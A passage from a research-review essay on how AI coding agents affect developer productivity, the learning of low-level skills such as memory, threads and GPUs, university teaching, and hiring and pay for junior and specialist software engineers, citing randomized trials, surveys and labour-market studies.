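METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic.

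The trials measured how AI changed the speed of people who knew their projects well, but had no less knowledgeable group for comparison. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 25% for the developer who gained most. Nobody has shown whether that developer knew more about low-level computing, had better prompts or simply had tasks that suited AI.

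Familiarity with agents can matter as much as knowledge of the subject. In a test at an industrial company, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that an agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks, work faster or produce better functions. A major cause was the developers' inexperience with agents. On the second day, 5 of 8 solutions made with the agent fully followed the company's programming standards, up from 2 of 10 on the first. Comparing these developers with younger ones who used agents every day could wrongly suggest that knowledge of robots was useless.

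### A direct test

Wang and colleagues say that research on coding agents concentrates on what agents can do alone, which helps explain why few studies measure what the person contributes. Researchers could adapt the method of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each person to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

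To test whether low-level knowledge helps, researchers could give everybody the same model and randomly assign half of the participants to a course on memory, threads and GPUs, and the rest to an equally long course on something else. Random assignment is needed because developers who already know about caches may also be more able or more interested in speed. Everybody would get the same practice with the agent before the tasks. Half of each group would then do the tasks with the agent and half by hand, and the agent would also do them alone.

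With invented numbers for how much faster each group makes a program, the results might look like this:

| | Took the low-level course | Took the other course | Advantage of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 times | 2 times | 100% |
| With the agent | 6 times | 5 times | 20% |
| Agent alone | 5 times | 5 times | none |

Here the course still helps, but much less than it did without agents, and people who did not take it do no better with the agent than the agent does alone. If the trained group reached 15 times with the agent, their advantage over the untrained group would be 200%, and agents would have made the knowledge more valuable.

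Such a test needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. For a difference of half a standard deviation, that is about 63. Finding out whether the advantage with the agent differs from the advantage by hand involves four averages instead of two, so it takes about twice as many per group, or roughly 500 people in all. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number, since one lucky or unlucky result would then count for less.

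The tasks should include some where the program already runs quickly enough, to check that the course does not just teach people to spend time on unnecessary optimization. Researchers should also plant faults such as false sharing in the agent's code and count how many each person catches, because measuring speed alone would not show the benefit of avoiding faults. Another group could receive Oliaro and colleagues' question bank instead of the course. If that group caught as many faults as the trained one, a company could give its programmers the questions rather than hire people who know the answers.

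## Whether developers still learn the lower layers

Developers usually learn the lower layers partly in courses and partly by fixing programs that break. Agents now do many of those repairs, so Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies even more to beginners, who never had the practice. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of using AI over hours rather than years, and on other kinds of knowledge, such as how to use a new library.

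### A trial with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program keeps several tasks going by switching to another whenever one has to wait. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

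Half of the developers had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and the other was a function that looks up records and handles missing ones. They then took a quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz while doing the tasks, but they had also been told to work as fast as they could.

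The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

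In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved a significant amount of time. Developers without it lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main trial, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met. The typical developer without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, Python gives a warning when a program creates an asynchronous task but never waits for its result, and a developer who has to fix this learns how such tasks run.

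### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
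| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the first three groups did about as well as the average developer without AI, or better. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but solved them on their own, and they were faster than everyone except the four who delegated everything. Those who had AI do their debugging were the slowest and had the lowest quiz scores. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

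The groups are very small, and participants chose how they worked. Those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the table does not prove that asking questions would have helped the others.

The trial lasted about an hour, covered one library and tested people minutes after they had finished. It contained nothing about hardware, although it involved switching among waiting tasks, which is related to how an operating system shares a processor. The assistant was also much weaker than current agents and left more of the work to its users. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the assistant did, because developers take even less part in the work and don't have to think through what to ask.

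### Understanding one's own code

Later experiments have tested whether people understand the program they have just produced, a narrower question than whether they have learned a general skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

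The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. When all the students then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group did not do clearly better, even though it started from better programs. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the effects of the better starting code and the weaker understanding roughly canceled out.

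In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. With the agent, however, beginners handed in first versions as good as those of the more knowledgeable students, so the quality of the program no longer indicated how much a student knew.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people each write one short Java function by hand, write another with an AI chat model, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three functions, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one count, and asked the participants to find them.

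| Code | Time to write | Planted errors found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten functions and 34% in AI-assisted ones. AI saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of checking. With four errors per function, it led to about one extra missed error for every three people. That loss was small compared with the time saved, and may be acceptable for a single function. The balance could be worse in a large system, where a developer may have to find the fault months later among thousands of functions.

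### Less time in the debugger

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) compares how programmers describe their work with and without AI. It analyzes 48 responses from people who had used AI for programming. Each person rated how well 26 statements described their work, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
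|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I read documentation to solve a problem | 4.25 | 3.31 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I learn new programming languages | 3.73 | 3.10 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

The drop in debugger use matters more for low-level knowledge than the drop in forum searches, because a debugger lets a developer pause a program and inspect its memory. Respondents said they still fixed about as many bugs. If so, they are fixing them with less direct observation of the running program, which fits Shen and Tamkin's finding about debugging.

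Averaged over all the statements, the 34 people with at least five years of experience gave ratings 0.64 points lower with AI. The 14 with less experience gave ratings 0.10 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from none. Most of this newer group had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little basis for comparison.

The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered after seeing it on a university mailing list or in online programming communities. They rated their own habits, partly from memory, and the questions did not distinguish agents from autocomplete. Expectations may also have influenced the answers. Mali and colleagues separately analyzed nine people who had never programmed with AI. This group expected AI to reduce their bug fixing by 1.78 points, while AI users reported almost no change.

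### Cognitive debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. It differs from technical debt, the extra future work that messy code creates, because a team can have clean code that none of its members understand.

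Storey saw a student team in an entrepreneurship course that, by the eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. In Naur's terms, the program had died, even though its team was still together.

Storey's warning signs include developers who are reluctant to change the code, changes with surprising results, and newcomers who cannot get up to speed despite good documentation. She recommends that developers explain to one another code they did not write, and suggests having an agent rebuild a feature differently so that the team can relearn it. She warns against having AI write all the explanations, because the team may then appear to understand a system that it does not. In November she described a prototype,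 *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), in which people put together guided paths through a system's design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests additions and flags outdated stops, but people choose what to include, because Storey thinks the effort of choosing builds understanding.

One student team is weak evidence that AI was to blame, because student projects also fell apart before AI and there was no similar team without AI for comparison. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. If agents can extend and repair a system reliably, the team's work requires less understanding, so the debt may shrink even while people's knowledge declines.

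A team can also lose track of its own system while every member still knows how caches and threads work. Storey notes that performance targets are often known to only a few people and gradually forgotten. Understanding the machine can help developers recover the reasons for a design that depends on it, as in Sanders's web service, where a single thread has sole use of the AI model. A developer who knows about threads could work out why the service was built that way, while one who doesn't would need a written explanation.

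### Who pays for the training

Junior developers have long offset much of the cost of their training by fixing small bugs and writing simple functions while they learn from senior colleagues. If an agent does that work for a few dollars, the employer still has to pay for the teaching but gets less in return. *Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 57 videos by software professionals, reports a recurring concern that juniors would lose the work that turns them into experts.

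The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that, as Gary Becker argued, firms are unwilling to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because another company can hire the worker as soon as the training is finished. Entry-level jobs got around this problem because juniors earned money for the firm while they learned. A law firm, for instance, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

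Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI takes over junior workers' tasks. They assume that trainees cannot afford to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later. The employer therefore teaches slowly, because a fully trained worker would leave.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit of value a year, a trainee earns nothing until the training ends, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. With s years left, the trainee will stay only if their current knowledge would earn them no more than e^(−rs) a year elsewhere. If the whole training lasts T years, the trainee has to start at e^(−rT), and everything they produce is worth, to the employer on the first day,

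T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. At a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years, and the trainee's output rises from 1/e, or about 37%, of the expert's output to all of it.

AI that can do only work below the 37% level doesn't change training, because trainees already start above that level. If AI can do the work of somebody at 60%, a trainee is useful only from that level up, so the employer must teach that much at once and has less training left to offer. Training shrinks to about 2.6 years, and the employer collects about 17% less, even before counting what AI could have produced in the trainee's place.

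AI can also make graduates more productive. If it doubled their output, they would produce about 3.3 times as much as a useful beginner (2 ÷ 0.6). Garicano and Rayo prove that if this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

For low-level work, the ratio could be high where one expert's improvements run on thousands of machines, and lower where a company occasionally needs a faster query. The model also covers only one expert and one trainee. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) studies the whole economy, where technology also changes which experts novices learn from, and therefore how much expertise the next generation has.

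If simple work no longer pays for training, the money has to come from elsewhere. Employers have reason to teach skills that are useful only in their own systems, since rivals gain little by hiring away people who have them. Knowledge of how caches, threads and GPUs work is useful almost everywhere, so Becker would expect employers not to fund teaching it. The cost would then fall mainly on learners, through lower pay, tuition or unpaid study, and on whoever funds universities. This already happens to some extent. Several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, so the company had not paid for their basic training. Companies with very large computing bills may still find it worthwhile to train people and risk losing some of them.

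### An operating systems course that allows AI

Universities can require students to learn something an employer would not pay to teach, but it is harder for them to check that students have learned it. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a course of 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that still taught traditional operating systems topics. Students coordinated threads and processes in C, handled signals (notifications that interrupt a running program) and scheduled processes. In one new exercise, they wrote hooks for Claude Code, small scripts that run at set points in the agent's work.

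Students could use AI for all the exercises. The median score was 100 on both exercises with automatic tests, so those tests gave the teachers almost no information. Each student also had 16 minutes to answer three typed questions from an AI examiner about their own code, with no other help.

One question was why a program recorded a signal when it arrived but printed the message later. The student gave sensible practical reasons but left out the one that depends on the operating system. A signal can arrive while the program is printing, and printing again at that point can corrupt the output or freeze the program. The answer got 3 out of 5, the score for students who can say what their code does but not why.

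Median scores on these examinations were 80, 81 and 88, and individual scores ranged from 15 to 100. Scores did not correlate with the quality of the submitted code (−0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but correlated moderately with the student's average grade in the degree (0.42). One student handed in code that looked machine-written, but explained it step by step and scored 92. Another could not explain a basic command in their own script.

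The course had no comparison group without AI, so it does not show that students now learn less about operating systems. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before the spread of generative AI, in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them. The researchers have not compared the AI examiner's grades with those of human examiners. A separate AI reviewer, which graded the code, wrongly took points off most students in the last exercise for a fault in a file the teachers had supplied.

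The method's model costs are no more than $1.37 per examination. In another course, which Sarne and colleagues cite, staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each.

### Other courses

Other teachers have allowed AI and moved the grading to what students can explain. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that required students to discuss their code in interviews. Exam scores did not change significantly from the two previous years. The upper-level courses in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) used written quizzes about each assignment, and students said the quizzes forced them to read and debug AI-written code before handing it in.

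Results were worse in a course where agents wrote both the specifications and the code. According to *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students built larger systems than they could have written by hand, but could rarely explain or modify them. They met a size target partly with code that did nothing. The paper recommends grading students on the specifications they write themselves, their reviews, and the code they can explain.

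Results from these courses suggest that students keep learning when they are tested without the agent, but this isn't proof, because the classes compared were taught in different years or by different teachers. Working developers usually don't take such tests, which reach only students who enroll, and US computing enrollment fell in autumn 2026.

### Agents as tutors

Agents could also make the lower layers easier to learn. Manuals for processors and operating systems are long and written for people who already know the subject. An agent can answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour, and refer to the learner's own program.

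AI can also set up experiments that used to take a beginner days. A student who wonders why summing a matrix by columns is slow could have an agent time the program on matrices with more and more rows. A 32-kilobyte L1 cache can hold the cache lines for 512 rows of a column, and a 1-megabyte L2 cache can hold those for about 16,000, so the student could predict where the program will slow down and then check. Predicting first matters because a student who only asks for the answer is in the same position as the people who had AI write everything.

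*AI Cosmos* (2026) gives evidence that a tutor's setup affects how much people learn. It compared three groups of learners working on programming problems. One had an ordinary AI assistant, one had an assistant that would not give complete solutions, and one had the restricted assistant plus a workbench for running and debugging code. The third group learned the most, among both weaker and stronger students. All three groups had AI, so the experiment does not show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

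Trials that include a group without AI have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews many of them across several subjects. Medical students who revised with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI than those who used ordinary internet resources. In a programming trial, learners with AI did 1.67 standard deviations better during practice but no better on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they had at most a slight advantage in modifying code. In another trial, neither free nor guided access to AI changed exam results, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

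*SortingHat* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching assistant for operating systems that looks up relevant material and creates exercises from each student's past work, with more practice on weak areas. Since a tutor like this can look up the facts, students can spend more time on diagnosis, the part of low-level knowledge that Shen and Tamkin's results suggest is most at risk.

The main obstacle may be that learners prefer the tools that teach them less. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognized that they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred it to the chatbot because it was quicker and easier. Anthropic's Claude Code has a learning mode, but developers have to choose to use it, and those with deadlines may not.

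## What employers hire and pay for

Official US statistics group developers who write operating systems with those who write computer games, so they cannot show whether employers now pay more for low-level knowledge. They do show trends for developers as a whole, and a few studies compare young workers with older ones, or some kinds of engineer with others.

### Developers as a whole

The US had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median pay was $135,980, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. The bureau expects their number to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, partly because of demand for AI products, robots and internet-connected devices.

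*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve Board economists, used a monthly household survey to track employment in occupations that rely heavily on programming. Employment was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

That estimate allows for slumps in the industries where coders work. Suppose the software and banking industries each employ 100 coders. If software shrinks by 10%, banking grows by 2%, and coders' share of each workforce stays the same, the number of coders should fall from 200 to 192. If only 180 are left, the other 12 jobs were lost for reasons specific to coding. AI is one possible reason, though Crane and Soto cannot rule out others.

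TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that higher productivity in software has so far led to more developers, because people bought so much more software. That would mean an elasticity above 1 in the earlier table on demand. Slower growth in coder employment doesn't refute this, but it suggests that demand has recently outpaced productivity by less than it used to.

US job postings for software developers have partly recovered from a deep fall. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, counts almost 15% more of them than in late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Postings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

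The choice of starting date makes the recovery look stronger than it is. In figures through January 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put software postings 31.8% below their February 2020 level and 0.8% above their level a year earlier. The two sets of figures imply that postings dipped just before Claude Code appeared, and that the rise since January 2025 is closer to 7%. This estimate is rough, since the group may have revised its data between the two releases. More recently, Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reported that demand for engineers had stalled by November and that tech companies were adding jobs mostly outside software.

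Advertised pay for developers rose by 2.1% in the year to December 2025, the same as in the labor market as a whole. This average doesn't show that agents changed the price of developers' skills in 2025, but pay could have risen for some developers and fallen for others. The mix of vacancies has changed a good deal. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), which used a program to classify the text of each advertisement, found that 69.3% of software postings were for senior roles by early 2026 and only 4.5% were for entry-level ones.

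### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published the study in August 2025 and have since extended it to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and software development is among the most exposed.

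Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment kept growing.

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gives a 20% fall for young developers, but that figure does not compare them with other young workers.

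Companies adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and base pay differed little between exposed and other occupations. Software developers are a slight exception on pay. For a while after ChatGPT appeared, base pay rose faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older developers.

That does not mean young developers got better offers. Suppose a company has five young developers on $80,000 and five on $120,000, an average of $100,000. If two of the lower-paid developers leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $105,000 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this kind of change in the workforce as one possible explanation. Their pay data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid technical jobs.

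One result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues bears on the argument that knowledge becomes less scarce first where it is written down and a machine can test it. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which is taught through courses and textbooks. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice. Low-level knowledge includes both, since a manual gives the length of a cache line but diagnosing false sharing takes practice. The researchers measured codified knowledge largely by the education a job requires, though, and the codified-knowledge result is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

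### Comparing workers within a firm

A company that is in trouble for other reasons may also employ many young people in exposed jobs. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare groups of workers inside the same firm. For each age group, their model is

expected employment = exp(α + β + γ)

where α is specific to a firm and an exposure group, β to a firm and a month, and γ to an exposure group and a month. The α term captures the firm's usual number of workers in that group. The β term captures anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a fall in sales. What remains is γ, the change in exposed jobs across all firms compared with the least exposed jobs.

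Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in highly exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed. If it cuts both groups to 90, β accounts for all of the change. If it cuts the exposed group to 72 and the other to 90, the exposed group has fallen by 20% relative to the other, because 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8. The comparison cannot rule out a shock that affects only some jobs in a firm. For example, a retailer might cancel software projects when borrowing becomes expensive but keep all its shops open.

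This method gave the study's earlier headline figures, a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September. In the August 2026 version, the within-firm results still show a relative decline, but they are less precise in some samples and more sensitive to how the researchers clean the data. The researchers now lead with the simple 19% gap, which requires no modeling choices. It is easier to understand but accounts for fewer other possible causes.

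The within-firm results also changed the timing of the decline. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say the decline becomes notable only in 2024. They attribute earlier losses at least partly to other factors and say the sharp fall in young software developers' employment has several causes. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024 than of one that starts in late 2022, when few companies were using these tools.

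### Rival explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but little on language models. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the relative decline for the most exposed young workers is still about 18 percentage points. The adjustment may miss part of the effect of interest rates, because it uses evidence from before 2020 that mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

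Another explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software vacancies more than doubled in 2022 and then fell further than those in other fields. By February 2025 they were about 35% below their level five years earlier, while vacancies for all jobs were 10% above theirs.

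Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back to its earlier level, but it has fallen about 17 points further.

Remote work may also have discouraged companies from hiring beginners, who learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. Adjusting for how often employers advertise remote jobs reduces the 18-point decline to 15 points. Other researchers, using online professional profiles, found that remote work explains considerably more.

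Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, halving the decline to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the adjusted decline is 6 points, which could be chance. Graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, which would be a cause separate from AI. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

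The researchers also dropped computer occupations and technology firms from the data, and the results hardly changed, so neither a slump in technology nor a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive explains the whole pattern. This test does not show that AI caused the decline among developers, because it excludes them.

National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP payroll records but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, where about half of all developers work, the difference was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey.

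SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed. These figures can miss a drop in entry-level hiring, because unemployment by occupation is based on a person's last job. A graduate who never got a first job as a developer does not count as an unemployed developer.

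### Copilot and the hiring of different engineers

The strongest evidence that an AI coding tool itself reduced hiring comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). The paper covers 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub before GitHub began selling its assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023.

Firms that choose an AI tool early differ from those that wait. For example, early adopters had been hiring faster. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates on which each firm was due to review its GitHub contract, which the firms and GitHub had set before Copilot went on sale. A review makes adoption easier because it brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve a new tool. The timing of a review had little to do with how many engineers the firm wanted.

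A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month. If the review affected hiring only by leading about one firm in five to adopt Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been roughly five times the average, or a fall of about 34% when calculated in logarithms. With quarterly data the estimated fall is 29%, but the range of likely values runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

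Raymond and Dillon checked whether the reviews simply coincided with budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot's launch did not affect technical hiring, and reviews after the launch did not affect the hiring of accountants. They also found no rise in departures.

They also split technical workers into eight roles, which comes closest to separating low-level work from the rest. A language model read descriptions of the jobs from before Copilot and scored how much of each consisted of coding tasks:

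| Role | Share of the work that is coding |
|---|---|
| Software engineer | 47% |
| Application developer | 36% |
| Data engineer | 33% |
| Quality assurance engineer | 22% |
| Infrastructure engineer | 19% |
| Cybersecurity engineer | 15% |
| Systems engineer | 7% |
| Design engineer | 5% |

Copilot reduced the hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%. Hiring did not detectably decline for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. Across the eight roles, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in the top four and positive in the bottom four. Coding mattered only for juniors, perhaps because a company can give a junior a well-defined piece of code to write, whereas senior engineers write code as part of designing a system.

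The table separates people who code a lot from people who code a little, and low-level specialists can be in either group, so it does not show a shift toward low-level knowledge. The systems engineers in the table do little coding of any kind, and the design engineers mostly design hardware, chips and products. Someone who writes GPU kernels or compilers spends much of the day on code, so the job probably falls under software engineer, the role in which junior hiring fell most.

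Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. They could not tell whether firms were responding to gains already seen or to what managers expected of AI. They estimate that Copilot accounts for 10% to 51% of the fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024, depending on how far the result applies to other adopters. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon, although a finding that Copilot cuts junior hiring does not obviously help Microsoft sell it.

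### Where the low-level specialists are

US official statistics used to come closer to the split, with separate codes for developers of applications and developers of systems software, as a table from WisConomy (2021), a Wisconsin state website, shows. The 2018 revision of the government's list of occupations merged the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and wages for newly defined occupations, May 2021* (2022) therefore treats "software developers", with nearly 1.4 million workers, as a new occupation. The household survey that Crane and Soto used also combines the two groups.

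Even the old split between systems and application developers would have been a crude guide to who used low-level knowledge. A systems developer might write an operating system's scheduler or its settings menus, while an application developer might tune the graphics of a video game.

Pay in neighboring occupations is not a reliable measure of what employers pay for low-level knowledge. Computer hardware engineers had a median of $161,740 in 2025, about 19% more than software developers, and the bureau's separate group of "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code, had $100,390. But pay does not consistently rise with closeness to the hardware. Developers at software publishers earned $164,550, more than the hardware engineers, while those at firms that provide computer services earned $132,050, so the employer can make as much difference as the occupation. These figures cover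 a single year, so they cannot show whether agents have changed the skill premium, the extra pay that workers with a given skill receive over those without it.

Indeed's categories have the same problem. In the year to January 2026, postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support fell by 13.5% while software postings held steady. People in those jobs run computer systems and help users, but few write the underlying software. Indeed's "senior" category includes any role that needs advanced specialized knowledge, so a rise in senior postings could reflect demand for compiler engineers or for project managers.

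None of these sources reports vacancies or pay separately for performance, GPU kernel, compiler, embedded or operating-system engineers. Researchers could build such figures from the job advertisements that companies such as Lightcast and Revelio Labs collect, by counting jobs that ask for CUDA, assembly or compiler experience. They would have to check what the work involves, since employers often list skills that a job hardly uses. They would also need data on total pay, because a specialist at an AI company may receive much of it in shares.

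### How the AI boom confuses the picture

Even if such data existed and showed that pay for GPU engineers had risen, agents would not necessarily be the cause. Heavy spending on AI chips could also raise their pay, because the same efficiency gain saves more on a larger computing bill. Making a program 1% more efficient saves $100,000 a year on a $10 million bill but $10 million on a $1 billion bill.

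An expert's value to such a company is roughly

C × (e − a)

where C is the yearly computing bill, e is the share of it that an expert working with agents can save, and a is the share that agents can save without one. The boom raises C. Better agents raise a, and may raise e as well. With invented numbers:

| | Computing bill | Saved with an expert | Saved by agents alone | Value of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
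| At first | $100 million | 10% | 2% | $8 million |
| Only the boom | $400 million | 10% | 2% | $32 million |
| Only better agents | $100 million | 12% | 10% | $2 million |
| Both | $400 million | 12% | 10% | $8 million |

In the last row, the expert is worth as much as in the first row, although agents have taken over most of the expert's advantage. If the company cut its computing bill back to $100 million, the expert's value would fall to $2 million. A student who saw only steady demand for GPU engineers would miss this risk. The expert would not be paid the full value, since pay also depends on how many other people could do the job.

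Researchers could separate the effect of agents from the effect of the boom by studying low-level engineers whom the boom hardly affects. Embedded engineers write software for devices such as cars and medical pumps, and they need to know about memory and processors. Agents can help with their work too, but their employers don't run huge data centers. Suppose that over two years pay rose by 30% for GPU engineers, 6% for web developers and 2% for embedded engineers. The 4-point gap between embedded engineers and web developers would suggest that agents had lowered the value of low-level knowledge, and the 28-point gap between GPU and embedded engineers would be mostly due to the boom.

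This comparison is reliable only if agents are about equally good at both kinds of low-level work, which may not be true. It also requires that people don't move between the two kinds. If AI companies recruit embedded engineers, carmakers have to pay more to keep theirs, and the boom raises pay in the comparison group too.

Raymond and Dillon's method avoids some of these problems. They point out that AI vendors sell upgrades through contracts with fixed review dates, so researchers can repeat the study for each generation of tools. A new version could compare hiring for low-level work at firms that got coding agents early with hiring at similar firms that got them later. Chip prices and excitement about AI would affect both groups at the same time, so a difference between them would point to the agents. The obstacle is sample size, since few firms employ many kernel engineers and Raymond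 and Dillon's estimates are imprecise even for all technical workers together.

The timing of changes in demand for GPU engineers would also help show what causes them. If demand falls soon after a new model gets much better at writing kernels, while spending on chips keeps rising, the agents are the likelier cause. If demand falls only when companies cut that spending, the boom was probably sustaining it.

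### How employers choose among applicants

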